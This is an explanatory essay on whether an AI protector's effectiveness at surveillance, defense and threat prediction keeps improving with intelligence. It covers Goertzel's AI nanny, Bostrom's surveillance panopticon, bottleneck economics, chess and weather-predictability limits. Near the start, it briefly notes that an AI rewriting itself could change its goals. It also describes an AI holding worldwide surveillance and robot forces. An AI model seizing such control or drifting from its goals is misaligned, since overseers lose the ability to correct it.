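# Whether returns to intelligence level off for surveillance, defense and threat prevention

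## What would it mean for protection to stop benefiting from intelligence?

Protective work aims to keep harm from happening. It includes predicting, detecting and responding to threats, closing off ways to attack, outplaying attackers, and preparing for dangers that nobody has thought of yet. People already do all of this in fields such as air defense, disease monitoring and computer security. Some researchers hope that an AI much more capable than any person could do it well enough to protect humanity from catastrophe. Whether it could depends partly on how protection improves as the protector gets smarter, and on whether more intelligence adds little beyond some level.

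The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, described one such protector. It would be somewhat more intelligent than people, have access to worldwide surveillance, control a large force of robots, and prevent the development of technologies that threatened its work. It would also have a strong inhibition against rapidly changing its own intelligence, and a mandate to hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. The inhibition matters because an AI that rewrites itself to become smarter may also change its goals. Goertzel thinks keeping those goals fixed through radical self-modification is a much harder problem than building the nanny, and accepts that the inhibition will leave the nanny less intelligent than it could have been.

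How much a protector loses if it stops getting smarter depends on the returns to intelligence. If protection levels off early, the protector can stop at that point and lose almost nothing. If it doesn't, stopping leaves the protector less effective than it could be, and the shortfall grows if somebody else builds a smarter system. Goertzel considered this objection to his proposed AI nanny and replied that the nanny would be like a highly intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps. That seems right as long as the people it supervises have no comparable AI of their own, which assumes the nanny has already succeeded in preventing one.

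Other versions of the idea depend more on an early plateau. *Narrow AI Nanny* holds that the protector need not be superintelligent, because a superintelligent one would bring back all the control problems it was meant to avoid. Goertzel (2012), in *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, allows for a nanny that holds off runaway machine intelligence forever, which would give a small yearly chance of failure much longer to add up.

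### The case for very strong protection

The best-known argument that civilization may need protection this strong is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back.

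The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing forbidden things, the world has no dependable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. These people include a few, the "apocalyptic residual", who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world GDP for over a decade. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

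Bostrom sorts the possible vulnerabilities into four types.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk, and well-meaning people set it off by accident | A physics experiment turns the planet into strange matter |
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | Anyone can build a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery |
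| 2a | Powerful actors gain an incentive to cause mass destruction | Whichever state launches its nuclear weapons first survives almost unharmed |
| 2b | A great many actors gain from slightly damaging acts that add up to devastation | The climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it really is |

Surveillance is mainly relevant to Type 1. Punishment doesn't deter people who are willing to die, so states would have to catch each of them while they were still preparing. Bostrom sketches a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI classifies the wearer's activity and passes anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. Bostrom calculated in 2019 that if the cost fell to around US$140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of world GDP, and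 savings on ordinary crime might more than cover it. The system would have to be in place beforehand, because a new Type 1 technology might come with only days or hours of warning. Bostrom doesn't say whether, overall, anyone should build it, and notes that it could also protect despots from rebellion.

*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, and that continued technological development is not guaranteed. The first objection applies well to scenarios that need hundreds of separate attackers, but less well to a pathogen that can kill billions from a single release, because one competent group is enough. Bostrom points out that both Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda sought biological and nuclear weapons.

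The proposal relies little on intelligence. The AI needs skill to recognize suspicious behavior, but most of the protection comes from having a camera on every person and an officer who can act. Even perfect domestic surveillance would not help much against Type 2a vulnerabilities, because the danger comes from states themselves. Bostrom's remedy for these is global governance strong enough to compel states.

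### What counts as intelligence

Intelligence here has a fairly narrow meaning, namely skill at predicting, planning, searching and designing. This is close to the definition in Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which is skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* criticizes Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* for moving between this meaning and two others, the ability to do most human cognitive tasks and a single measurable quantity of general mental effectiveness. The criticism is relevant here because plotting protection as a function of intelligence assumes that intelligence is such a quantity.

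Speed, number of copies, data and physical means are separate inputs, and returns on a single task can follow a different curve for each. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person who worked ten times faster would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a bit sooner than one. Physical means can also limit what skill achieves. In an example from *Intermediate Superintelligence*, a crane operator needs plenty of skill but can't lift faster than the crane. A protector whose results have stopped improving with skill may still gain a lot from better sensors or more interceptors. Because these inputs work together, adding that equipment may also let further skill improve results again.

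Skill in this sense has no established unit, so "doubling" it in the examples below is a convenience. A different scale would change the shape of the curves, but if no amount of skill gets a detector past 90%, that ceiling would remain on any scale.

### Three curves

Suppose that a protector starts at skill 1 and keeps doubling. The figures are invented, and each column is a different task.

| Skill | Logarithmic growth: plots uncovered per year | Approach to a ceiling: share of launches detected | Threshold: chance of deflecting an asteroid |
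|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 20 | 70% | 0% |
| 4 | 30 | 80% | 0% |
| 8 | 40 | 85% | 100% |
| 16 | 50 | 87.5% | 100% |
| 1,024 | 110 | 89.96% | 100% |

In the first column, every doubling uncovers ten more plots. Returns diminish because each further plot takes more skill than the one before, but the total has no upper limit. Owen Cotton-Barratt explains in *Areas of endeavour* why this pattern may be common. If a field has many unrelated problems whose difficulty ranges over several orders of magnitude, and the hard ones are no more valuable than the easy ones, each doubling of resources brings roughly the same benefit. The argument concerns resources rather than skill, and Cotton-Barratt warns that it can fail near the beginning and end of a field.

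Bostrom's paper contains a protective example, although he doesn't present it as one. He suggests that halving the number of people in the apocalyptic residual might cut Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10%. Nobody knows in advance whether a new weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone alive, so the number of attackers needed to devastate civilization is uncertain over several orders of magnitude. Halving the residual covers about a third of one order of magnitude, which is 5 to 10% of the cases if the uncertainty is spread evenly over three to six orders. Each further halving removes the same amount of risk, until nobody is left.

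The second column shows saturation, a stronger claim than diminishing returns. Each doubling halves the distance to a ceiling of 90%, perhaps because one launch in ten leaves no trace in the sensor data. Ten doublings bring the protector to 89.96%, and no number of further doublings would bring it above 90%.

These two patterns are hard to tell apart while improvement continues. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* describes a thinker who pursues the most promising lines of inquiry first, where promise falls off so steeply that the total gain is bounded, and notes that over a long range of effort the result looks much like logarithmic growth. If one task gains 10 points with every doubling, and another's gains start at 10 and shrink by a tenth each time, their totals after three doublings are 30 and 27.1, a difference that noisy data could easily hide. After twenty doublings the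 totals are 200 and about 88, and the second will never pass 100. A record of steady improvement is therefore weak evidence that no ceiling exists.

Returns to intelligence can also stop at a threshold. The protector fails below some level of skill and succeeds above it, and skill beyond that level adds nothing. Bostrom mentions natural dangers of this kind, such as meteors, which civilization could deal with for good once it had the technology to deflect them. Thresholds can also come from long plans. *Intermediate Superintelligence* observes that small differences in ability compound over the steps of a complex task, so a modest improvement can make an unachievable task straightforward. If a plan has 20 steps that must all work, a planner who gets each step right 80% of the time succeeds about 1% of the time. At 95% per step the plan succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 82%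 of the time. Below 80% per step, improvements barely change the plan's chance of success, so someone who saw only that range would conclude that skill hardly matters.

### Ceilings when somebody is fighting back

For threats that don't react to protective measures, such as asteroids, the only limit to look for is on absolute performance, meaning how well the protector does the job. Hackers and hostile states do react, so it also matters how far the protector's ability exceeds theirs.

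Suppose, as a crude rule, that the protector's chance of stopping an attack equals its own skill divided by the combined skill of both sides. With skill 3 against 1, it stops 75% of attacks. If both sides double their skill, to 6 against 2, it still stops 75%. The protector's added skill helped, because if it had stayed at 3 while the attacker rose to 2, it would have stopped only 60%. But an observer who saw only the constant success rate might decide that intelligence had stopped helping.

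Some contests have a ceiling that holds whatever the opponent does. A player of noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) who makes no mistakes can always force a draw, even against a superintelligence. A protector whose task had that structure could safely stop improving, whereas under the crude rule it could stop only if its opponents stopped too.

### A flat success rate can hide large gains

Residual risk is the yearly chance of catastrophe that remains despite protection. It falls tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%, when a protector goes from preventing catastrophe in 99% of years to preventing it in 99.9%, even though 99% already looks nearly perfect. If the yearly risk is a constant p, the chance of surviving n years is (1 − p)^n.

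| Yearly risk | Chance of surviving 200 years | Chance of surviving 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 82% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 98% | 90% |
| 0.001% | 99.8% | 99% |

The yearly success rates in the table all fall between 99% and 100%, but over a thousand years the improvement from the lowest to the highest is the difference between near-certain destruction and near-certain survival. The value of further improvement does eventually level off, as the last row shows, but the point at which it does depends on how long the protection has to last. A yearly risk of 0.01% might be good enough for Goertzel's 200-year nanny. At that same risk, *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?* puts the chance of surviving a million years at about 1 in 10^43.

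In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad works through the philosopher Toby Ord's simple model of the same effect. If every century has the same value v and carries the same risk r, the expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r. At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth as much as four centuries, and at 0.1% it is worth nearly a thousand.

Thorstad uses the model to argue for caution about such gains. Removing all of the risk in this century alone is worth no more than one extra century, because the old danger returns afterward. Cutting the risk by 90% in every century, starting from 20%, is worth 45 centuries. The large values therefore depend on lasting protection, and a protector meant to work for centuries has to be judged on whether it can keep the risk down throughout them.

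Keeping the risk constant may still not be enough. *What is existential security?* quotes Ord's calculation that a steady risk of 1% per century gives humanity another 100 centuries on average. If the risk instead starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each century, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe is about 90%. Ord suggests that the supply of new man-made dangers may be limited. If so, the risk could fall as that supply ran out, even under a protector that had stopped getting smarter.

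## Does being smarter stop paying in general?

Nobody has measured how protection as a whole improves with intelligence, but researchers have long argued about whether intelligence has diminishing returns in general. Most of the argument concerns science and the economy. The two sides disagree mainly about how far a smart system can get around shortages of things like time and data, and about how close people already are to the best possible performance.

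### What else a task needs

Economists define the marginal return to labor as what one more worker adds when everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring another pilot. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the CEO of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that people should similarly ask how much being smarter helps with a given task, and over what period. He lists five factors that can limit how much intelligence helps, and each has a likely counterpart in protective work.

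| Limiting factor | Amodei's example | Similar case in protection |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace, so experiments take time | A factory needs weeks to make enough vaccine |
| Need for data | Physicists have many theories and too few accelerator results to choose between them | A plotter has written nothing down |
| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict the motion of three orbiting bodies very far ahead | A border clash may or may not grow into a war |
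| Constraints from humans | Clinical trials have to meet legal requirements | Police need a warrant to search a house |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | An interceptor can only fly so fast |

Intelligence and these other inputs are often complements, meaning a task needs both and adding only one soon stops helping. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) gives a formula for this, in which machines do some of the tasks in a research project, people do the rest, and a slow task holds up the whole project. In the paper's main example, machines account for a third of the spending. Even if their skill became unlimited, research would go only 2.25 times as fast.

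In this example, a task's share of the spending equals its share of the time, so machines that finish instantly remove a third of the time and make the project 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory can then move the money it spent on machines to the human tasks, which makes the project 1.5 times as fast again, for a total speedup of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25.

The ceiling is much higher if machines also take over work from people. If machines start out doing half of the tasks, Jones's formula gives these speeds relative to the starting point.

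| Machine skill | People keep all their tasks | Machines take over 90% of people's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 2 |
| 10 times higher | 1.7 | 14 |
| 100 times higher | 2.0 | 59 |
| Unlimited | 2.25 | 225 |

Both columns level off, but one has a ceiling a hundred times higher than the other's. So a protector that seems to have stopped gaining from intelligence may only be limited by the tasks that people still do for it.

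How strongly slow tasks hold up a project is an empirical question. Jones takes his value from estimates across hundreds of scientific and technological fields, although these come from data on human teams rather than machines. He also points out that a computer can run a regression in a minute that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet his own field, economics, hasn't sped up to match.

The formula also assumes a fixed list of tasks, and a smart enough system might find a way to skip one. Amodei likewise expects his own limiting factors to hold intelligence back at first but matter less over time, as AI designs laboratory methods that replace slow animal experiments or helps to build the bigger accelerator. He treats only the physical laws as absolute. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, an online discussion of the essay, one commenter goes further and doubts that anyone could be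 confident that most of these bottlenecks can't be avoided.

Amodei's best example is CRISPR, a gene-editing technique that scientists adapted from the immune system of bacteria. Biologists had known about the bacterial system since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for anyone to realize that it could be used to edit genes in general. For much of that time, biologists seem to have lacked the idea rather than the data. Amodei thinks more and better researchers could make discoveries of this kind at least ten times as often.

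A protector's returns to intelligence could be high when it has years to prepare and low in an emergency. With ten years, it could design better sensors and persuade governments to change slow procedures. Once a six-hour attack has begun, it has to work with the sensors and procedures that already exist.

### How close people are to the best possible

François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine intelligence, thinks intelligence itself has a limit. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In posts from March 2026, which the economics writer Noah Smith quotes in Noahpinion, Chollet calls it a conversion ratio with an upper bound. On this view, increasing intelligence is like making a ball rounder, because there's little left to improve once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere.

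For example, suppose a learner sees 100 tosses of a bent coin and has to estimate how often it lands heads. If the true figure is near 50%, the estimate will typically be off by about 5 percentage points. A superintelligence that knew nothing else about the coin could do no better, because the 100 tosses contain no more information. It would need 400 tosses to halve the error.

But this bound applies to learning from data, and some problems don't need more data. The rules of chess fit on a page and determine perfect play. A player who falls short of it lacks computation, and Chollet's ratio doesn't limit how much a machine can gain from more computation. Chollet also accepts that individual people aren't quite at the bound and that machines have other advantages, such as speed and perfect recall, though he thinks people can get most of these from external tools.

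Smith disagrees about the tools. People who work together have to put what they know into words, and some patterns may be too complicated for that. He points to language, which decades of research failed to reduce to simple rules and which AI now handles well. If other parts of the world follow similarly complicated patterns, a machine that holds huge amounts of data in its working memory could use them even if it were no smarter than a person. Smith offers this as a possibility, and language is his only clear case.

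His argument about copying is stronger. Anyone who builds more data centers can run more AI workers, whereas the number of human workers depends on the birth rate. He also expects AI to collect practical knowledge now scattered among a company's employees by recording what each of them does. None of this requires a machine to be smarter than people. Even if more intelligence no longer made an AI better at preventing threats, running more copies of it could still help, for example by watching ten thousand laboratories at once.

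Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that few real-world tasks leave room for AI to surpass people by as much as it does in chess. In many other tasks, they think, irreducible error is high and people already perform close to that limit. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, distinguishes three sources of human limits: too little computation (as in chess), limits that belong to the task itself (as in writing), and missing knowledge (as in medical research). More computing power mainly helps with the first.

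As tests of their view, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology* describes these predictions as already false or soon to be.

The wider claim is hard to test because nobody can observe irreducible error directly. The machine-learning lecture *Understanding human level performance* explains that developers often use human error to estimate it. If untrained people misread 3% of a set of medical images, the lowest possible error is at most 3%. A radiologist would probably make fewer mistakes, and a group of radiologists fewer still. Each result lowers the estimate without showing that another group couldn't lower it further.

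The limit also changes with the data. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (Yan and Rahal, 2024) criticizes the usual division of error into reducible and irreducible parts, and distinguishes true randomness from error that better knowledge could remove. An illness that doesn't show up on an X-ray may be obvious in a blood test. A protector that has learned all it can from its present sensors could therefore still have much to learn from other data.

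*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, makes a related objection. It agrees that some error is irreducible but sees no reason to expect the limit to be at the human level. The most skilled person in a village of 100 usually loses to the most skilled person in a city of a million, and better tools keep raising the record. Evolution also never selected people for forecasting elections accurately. The objection seems right about where the limit is likely to be, but it doesn't show that there is much room to improve on the best people at any particular task.

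### Evidence from people

If returns to intelligence level off early, they might already do so among people. *The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability among Top Earners* (2023), by Marc Keuschnigg, Arnout van de Rijt and Thijs Bol, seems to show this. They matched the wages of about 59,000 Swedish men to their scores on ability tests taken for military service. Ability and pay rose together over most of the range, but above about €60,000 a year, average ability stayed flat at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the people just below them in pay.

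This is weaker evidence for a plateau than it looks, because the study measures average ability at each level of pay, while a protector would want to know how results change with ability. Suppose each extra point of ability adds the same amount to a person's expected pay, but luck occasionally multiplies someone's pay by ten. Most of the very highest earners would then be lucky people of fairly ordinary ability. Average ability would level off at the top of the pay scale even though more ability still raised everyone's expected pay.

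Studies that measure ability first and then look at later outcomes find no plateau. *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (Matt Brown, Jonathan Wai and Christopher Chabris, 2021) used four long-running studies of 48,558 people in the United States and Britain to compare ability in youth with later education, work, health and social life. It found no level beyond which more ability stopped helping. Most of the relationships were either straight lines or close to zero, and fitting curves instead of straight lines explained on average only about 0.1% more of the variation in outcomes.

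The same seems to be true at the very top. Gregory Park, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow (2007), in *Contrasting Intellectual Patterns Predict Creativity in the Arts and Sciences*, followed 2,409 people for more than 25 years. All had scored in the top 1% on a university entrance test by age 13. Even within this group, higher scores went with more creative accomplishments in adulthood.

These results count against a plateau within the human range, but they are weak evidence about machines. People's brains are roughly alike in size and speed, while one AI system can have thousands of times the computing power of another. Returns could also rise steadily across the human range and level off just above it. Careers also reward people for being ahead of others, and those rewards can continue after the work itself has stopped getting better.

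Chess is one of the few activities in which people can measure how much room there is above the best human, and Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026) does so using handicaps. When a computer first beat the world champion in 1997, removing one of its pawns would have been enough to put the human back in front. The best programs can now give up the equivalent of about 2.4 pawns. The champion's lead over an average grandmaster is worth roughly one pawn, less than half the best program's lead over the champion. Comparing grandmasters with each other would not have revealed how much room remained above them. Chess skill may still have a ceiling, and one estimate in the post, which comes from an AI model, puts perfect play at three to five pawns above grandmasters.

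### Using intelligence to build more intelligence

The best-known argument against an early plateau concerns machines that improve themselves. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asks how much further improvement a machine gets from reinvesting each improvement. He compares this to k in a nuclear reactor, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. In the first reactor, k was only 1.0006, but the neutron count still doubled every two minutes.

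Yudkowsky describes a "fizzle" in which returns are logarithmic. If a machine puts in 1,000 units of work and gains the natural logarithm of that, it gains 6.908 units. Adding these to the original 1,000 raises the gain to 6.915, and another round barely changes it. He thinks this is unlikely, mainly because of human evolution. If each improvement had been much harder to reach than the one before, evolution should have taken longer and longer for each step, and he sees no sign of this in the fossil record.

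He also argues from the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking with less energy. If additional thinking were of little benefit, evolution would tend to shrink the brain and free the energy for other uses. Human brains instead grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so additional thinking must have been worth the energy it required during much of that time.

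One objection is that people owe most of their lead over chimpanzees to language, which lets knowledge build up over generations, and that a species can gain language only once. Yudkowsky accepts that such thresholds exist but doubts that they are all in the past. Machines might, for instance, copy whole skills from one mind to another.

The evolutionary argument seems fairly good evidence against a general ceiling just below the human level, and weaker evidence about anything above it. It also doesn't show what a smarter machine could do to protect people. A vastly more intelligent machine could still have to wait just as long for a vaccine trial. Part of the value of a bigger brain also probably came from outwitting other people, which helps only while they are less clever.

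A 2018 post from Princeton CITP, a technology policy center, uses chess to argue against an intelligence explosion. Over more than 30 years, the ratings of the best chess programs rose in a nearly straight line, even though computing power grew exponentially and algorithms improved at a similar pace. If designing AI is like playing chess, exponential growth in a machine's intelligence would bring only linear growth in its skill at designing AI.

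The choice of scale matters a lot here. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and every 400 points multiply the odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. The programs had diminishing returns in rating points, but not obviously in the odds of winning.

### Why test scores flatten

The same ratings show why scores on AI benchmarks (standard tests that developers use to compare systems) level off even when ability doesn't. Suppose a program gains 100 rating points a year and always plays an opponent that started at the same rating and never improves. The program's expected score rises from 50% to 64% in the first year, then to 76%, 85%, 91% and 95%. The yearly gain shrinks from 14 percentage points to 4, although the program improves by the same amount each year.

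Any test with a maximum score has this problem, because a system that already answers 95% correctly can gain only 5 more percentage points. Mistakes in the answer key can make the curve flatten even sooner. If 3% of the official answers are wrong, a system that is always right will score 97%.

Scores that level off near the top of a test are weak evidence that more intelligence has stopped helping. Harder questions would give better evidence, and so would counting the remaining errors, which can halve while the score barely changes. If a much stronger system still does no better than a strong one on a new, harder test, a real ceiling becomes more plausible.

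### The mathematical results of 2026

The clearest recent evidence that performance can exceed the human level comes from mathematics. In 2026, a counterexample found with an AI model showed that the Jacobian conjecture, which Noahpinion describes as an 87-year-old open problem, is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture was about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. The conjecture was that another polynomial map can undo the first whenever a certain quantity calculated from the first map's derivatives is a nonzero constant.

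AI also made progress on the problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left unsolved. According to The Decoder, an OpenAI model in May 2026 disproved his 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

People had worked on these problems for decades and were still not close to the limit of what was possible. More computation might explain some of the success, since machines can try far more ideas than people can. But the mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), thought it highly unlikely that brute force would have found this counterexample. That suggests machines have become better at choosing where to look, which is much closer to intelligence in the narrow sense.

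Mathematics suits AI unusually well for two reasons. A problem's statement and the rules of logic contain everything needed to solve it, so a shortage of data can't hold the AI back. Checking an answer can also be much easier than finding it. To check a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a mathematician can calculate the determinant of the map's derivatives and confirm that the map sends two different points to the same place. Clifford Sosin, an investor whom Smith quotes, similarly says that reasoning can fill the gaps between known facts in orderly fields like mathematics and coding, but can't produce new facts. Jones's model predicts enormous gains from superintelligence in pure mathematics and software design, and perhaps only modest ones in drug development, where experiments take up much of the work.

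### Which protective tasks are like mathematics

High returns to intelligence are likely in some computer security work, at least until the defender runs out of flaws to find. A defender who has a program's full code has most of the information needed to find its flaws, and can often confirm a suspected flaw by running an attack on a copy. Amodei suggests asking whether a discovery could have come years earlier, and a flaw that sat in public code for a decade clearly could have been found sooner. Parts of cryptography are similar, and AI solved an open problem there in 2026.

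Other tasks are only partly like this. A protector could design a vaccine mostly by computation, but would have to test it in cells, animals and people. It could calculate how to deflect an asteroid, but the calculation would be only as accurate as telescope measurements of the orbit, and somebody would still have to launch the spacecraft.

Finding a plotter who has told nobody and bought nothing is much less like mathematics, because the facts that would identify the plotter aren't in anyone's records. Forecasting a war is perhaps the least like mathematics, because the leaders may not have decided what they will do, and the forecaster can't check the answer until it is too late to act.

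## How far ahead can a threat be predicted?

An earlier warning gives a protector more time to act. For some physical systems, physicists can estimate the earliest possible warning. Nobody can do this for wars or elections, but several tournaments now compare AI systems with very good human forecasters, and by late 2026 the two performed about equally well.

### Chaos and the prediction horizon

A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. Suppose a forecaster measures the starting state with an error of δ, and errors grow at a rate λ, so that after a time t the error is δe^(λt). The forecast stays useful until the error reaches Δ, the most that the forecaster can tolerate. Setting δe^(λT) equal to Δ gives the prediction horizon:

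T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

The system determines λ and the purpose of the forecast determines Δ, so a forecaster can extend the horizon only by reducing δ, usually by measuring better. Each tenfold reduction in δ adds ln(10)/λ to the horizon, however good the measurements already were. If errors double every two days, that is about 6.6 days.

Heninger (2023) analyzes a simplified game of pinball for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. The ball bounces between three round disks on a flat, frictionless board. Each disk has a radius of 2 cm, and the gaps between them are 5 cm. If the ball arrives slightly off its expected path, it hits a different part of the curved edge and leaves at a different angle, so the error grows as the ball travels to the next disk. Each bounce multiplies the error by at least twice the gap divided by the radius, or 2 × 5/2 = 5.

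Suppose the error starts at the size of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ m. Twelve bounces multiply it by 5¹², or about 244 million, to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so the forecaster can no longer tell whether the ball will hit the next disk. Someone who could only measure to a tenth of a millimeter could predict about 3 bounces. A millionfold improvement in precision therefore adds fewer than 9 bounces, or about 1.4 for each factor of ten.

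Heninger argues that nobody can predict the ball's path much further ahead, because quantum mechanics makes its velocity less certain as its position becomes more certain. The rules of the game are simple geometry, and a superintelligence would know them no better than a student does.

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, conclude that chaotic systems offer diminishing returns to intelligence. They accept that the statistics of a chaotic system can remain predictable when its exact path isn't. A forecaster who can't say whether it will rain in Chicago on a particular day next spring can still estimate the number of wet days well.

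### Is two weeks the limit for weather?

The formula allows a horizon of any length if the starting error is small enough. In 1969, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that weather is harder to predict than the formula implies, because errors in small features of the atmosphere grow faster than errors in large ones.

*The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) explains the argument using a weather model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and treats the air in each box as uniform. Suppose the model can forecast low-pressure systems 7 days ahead, and all of its errors come from details smaller than a box. Halving the size of the boxes leaves only errors in still smaller details, but in Palmer's example these grow twice as fast, so the forecast extends by only 3.5 days. Halving the boxes again adds 1.75 days. The total approaches 7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 14 days, and no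 increase in computing power can extend the forecast beyond that.

In *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems*, Brisch and Kantz (2019) give a formula for chaos of this kind, in which the growth rate rises without limit as the error shrinks. They fitted it to published results from an American weather model and got a maximum horizon of 15 to 16 days. The table compares their fit with ordinary chaos, with λ chosen so that the two agree in the first row.

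| Starting error (share of the largest possible error) | Horizon under ordinary chaos | Horizon under Brisch and Kantz's fit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.2 days | 12.2 days |
| 1% | 24.3 days | 15.0 days |
| 0.1% | 36.5 days | 15.7 days |
| 0.01% | 48.6 days | 15.8 days |
| Approaching zero | No limit | 15.9 days |

Returns diminish under ordinary chaos, but they level off completely under the kind Lorenz described. Brisch and Kantz's fit is fairly rough evidence about the real atmosphere, since they read their data off another paper's graph of how errors grow in a model. But other methods give similar answers. In *What is the predictability limit of midlatitude weather?* (2019), Zhang, Sun and colleagues used much more detailed models and found that useful forecasts reached about 10 days ahead, and that cutting the starting error tenfold would add up to 5 more days.

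Machine-learning models that learn to forecast from about 40 years of past weather have reopened the question. On many measures, they beat the best models that calculate the physics. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) used one such model, GraphCast, to look for better starting states. They ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, worked out which small changes to the starting state would have reduced the error, and repeated this many times. Across 732 starting times in 2020, these changes cut the ten-day forecast error by an average of 86%. In a smaller set of cases, the forecasts still had some skill after 33 days.

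However, the method works only when the weather being forecast is already known. It shows that starting states exist from which GraphCast can follow the real weather for a month, but not that anyone could identify them beforehand. The changes to the starting states may also partly make up for GraphCast's own faults, because when Vonich and Hakim put the same states into a second model, Pangu-Weather, the improvement peaked at 21% on day four. A follow-up paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, again with hindsight. This reduced the error by about as much, so the first method's success doesn't show that the original measurements were at fault.

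The 33 days may also be weak evidence about the atmosphere, because machine-learning models mostly lack the very rapid growth of tiny errors that causes Lorenz's limit. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four recent models and found that they still reproduce this rapid early growth poorly.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace this to the training data, which leave out small and fast features. They ran four versions of Pangu-Weather, with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. In the versions with shorter steps, small errors grew faster, which is closer to how the real atmosphere behaves, but the forecasts were worse. The useful range fell from 9.3 days with 24-hour steps to 2.0 days with 1-hour steps. Some of this drop may occur because the 1-hour version takes 24 times as many steps, and each step can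 add error. But the same pattern appeared in a simpler mathematical system, where models trained on every detail forecast about seven times worse than models trained on only the large features.

Machine learning has shown that a forecaster can learn the average effect of small features without tracking each one, and few people expected this to work so well. Hassanzadeh and colleagues mention an old estimate that forecasting from past data alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records. That estimate assumed a much cruder way of learning from the data, so it is a good reason to be careful with claims that something is impossible for any intelligence.

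The two-week limit looks firmer because it doesn't depend on the forecaster's method, but nobody has proved it for the real atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim note that Lorenz's 1969 model left out some important processes, and that more realistic simulations put the limit somewhat beyond two weeks. Better measurements and models could probably give a protector several more days of warning about storms, but probably not several more months.

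### Threats that more observation can settle

Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 in December 2024 and soon found that it might hit Earth on December 22, 2032. NASA's estimate of the chance of impact rose to 3.1% on February 18, 2025, the highest it had ever given for an asteroid that large, then fell to 0.004% over the next six days.

The same process caused the rise and the fall. Suppose the first observations narrow the asteroid's possible positions on the day of the encounter to a line 1.3 million km long. The Earth is about 13,000 km wide, so if it lies on that line, it covers 1% of the line's length. More observations shorten the line to 400,000 km. If the Earth is still on it, the chance of an impact rises to about 3%, although nothing about the asteroid has changed. If another night's data then shorten the line to 100,000 km and the Earth is no longer on it, the chance drops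 to almost nothing.

The astronomers already had an excellent theory of how asteroids move, so a superintelligence with the observations available on February 18 would have arrived at roughly the same 3%. It might have thought to look elsewhere, such as in old telescope images that happened to include the asteroid, but it would still have needed the images.

More precise observations greatly extend orbit forecasts because errors usually grow in proportion to time instead of exponentially, unless the object passes close to a planet. Measuring ten times as precisely can extend the forecast about tenfold, whereas it adds 1.4 bounces to a pinball forecast.

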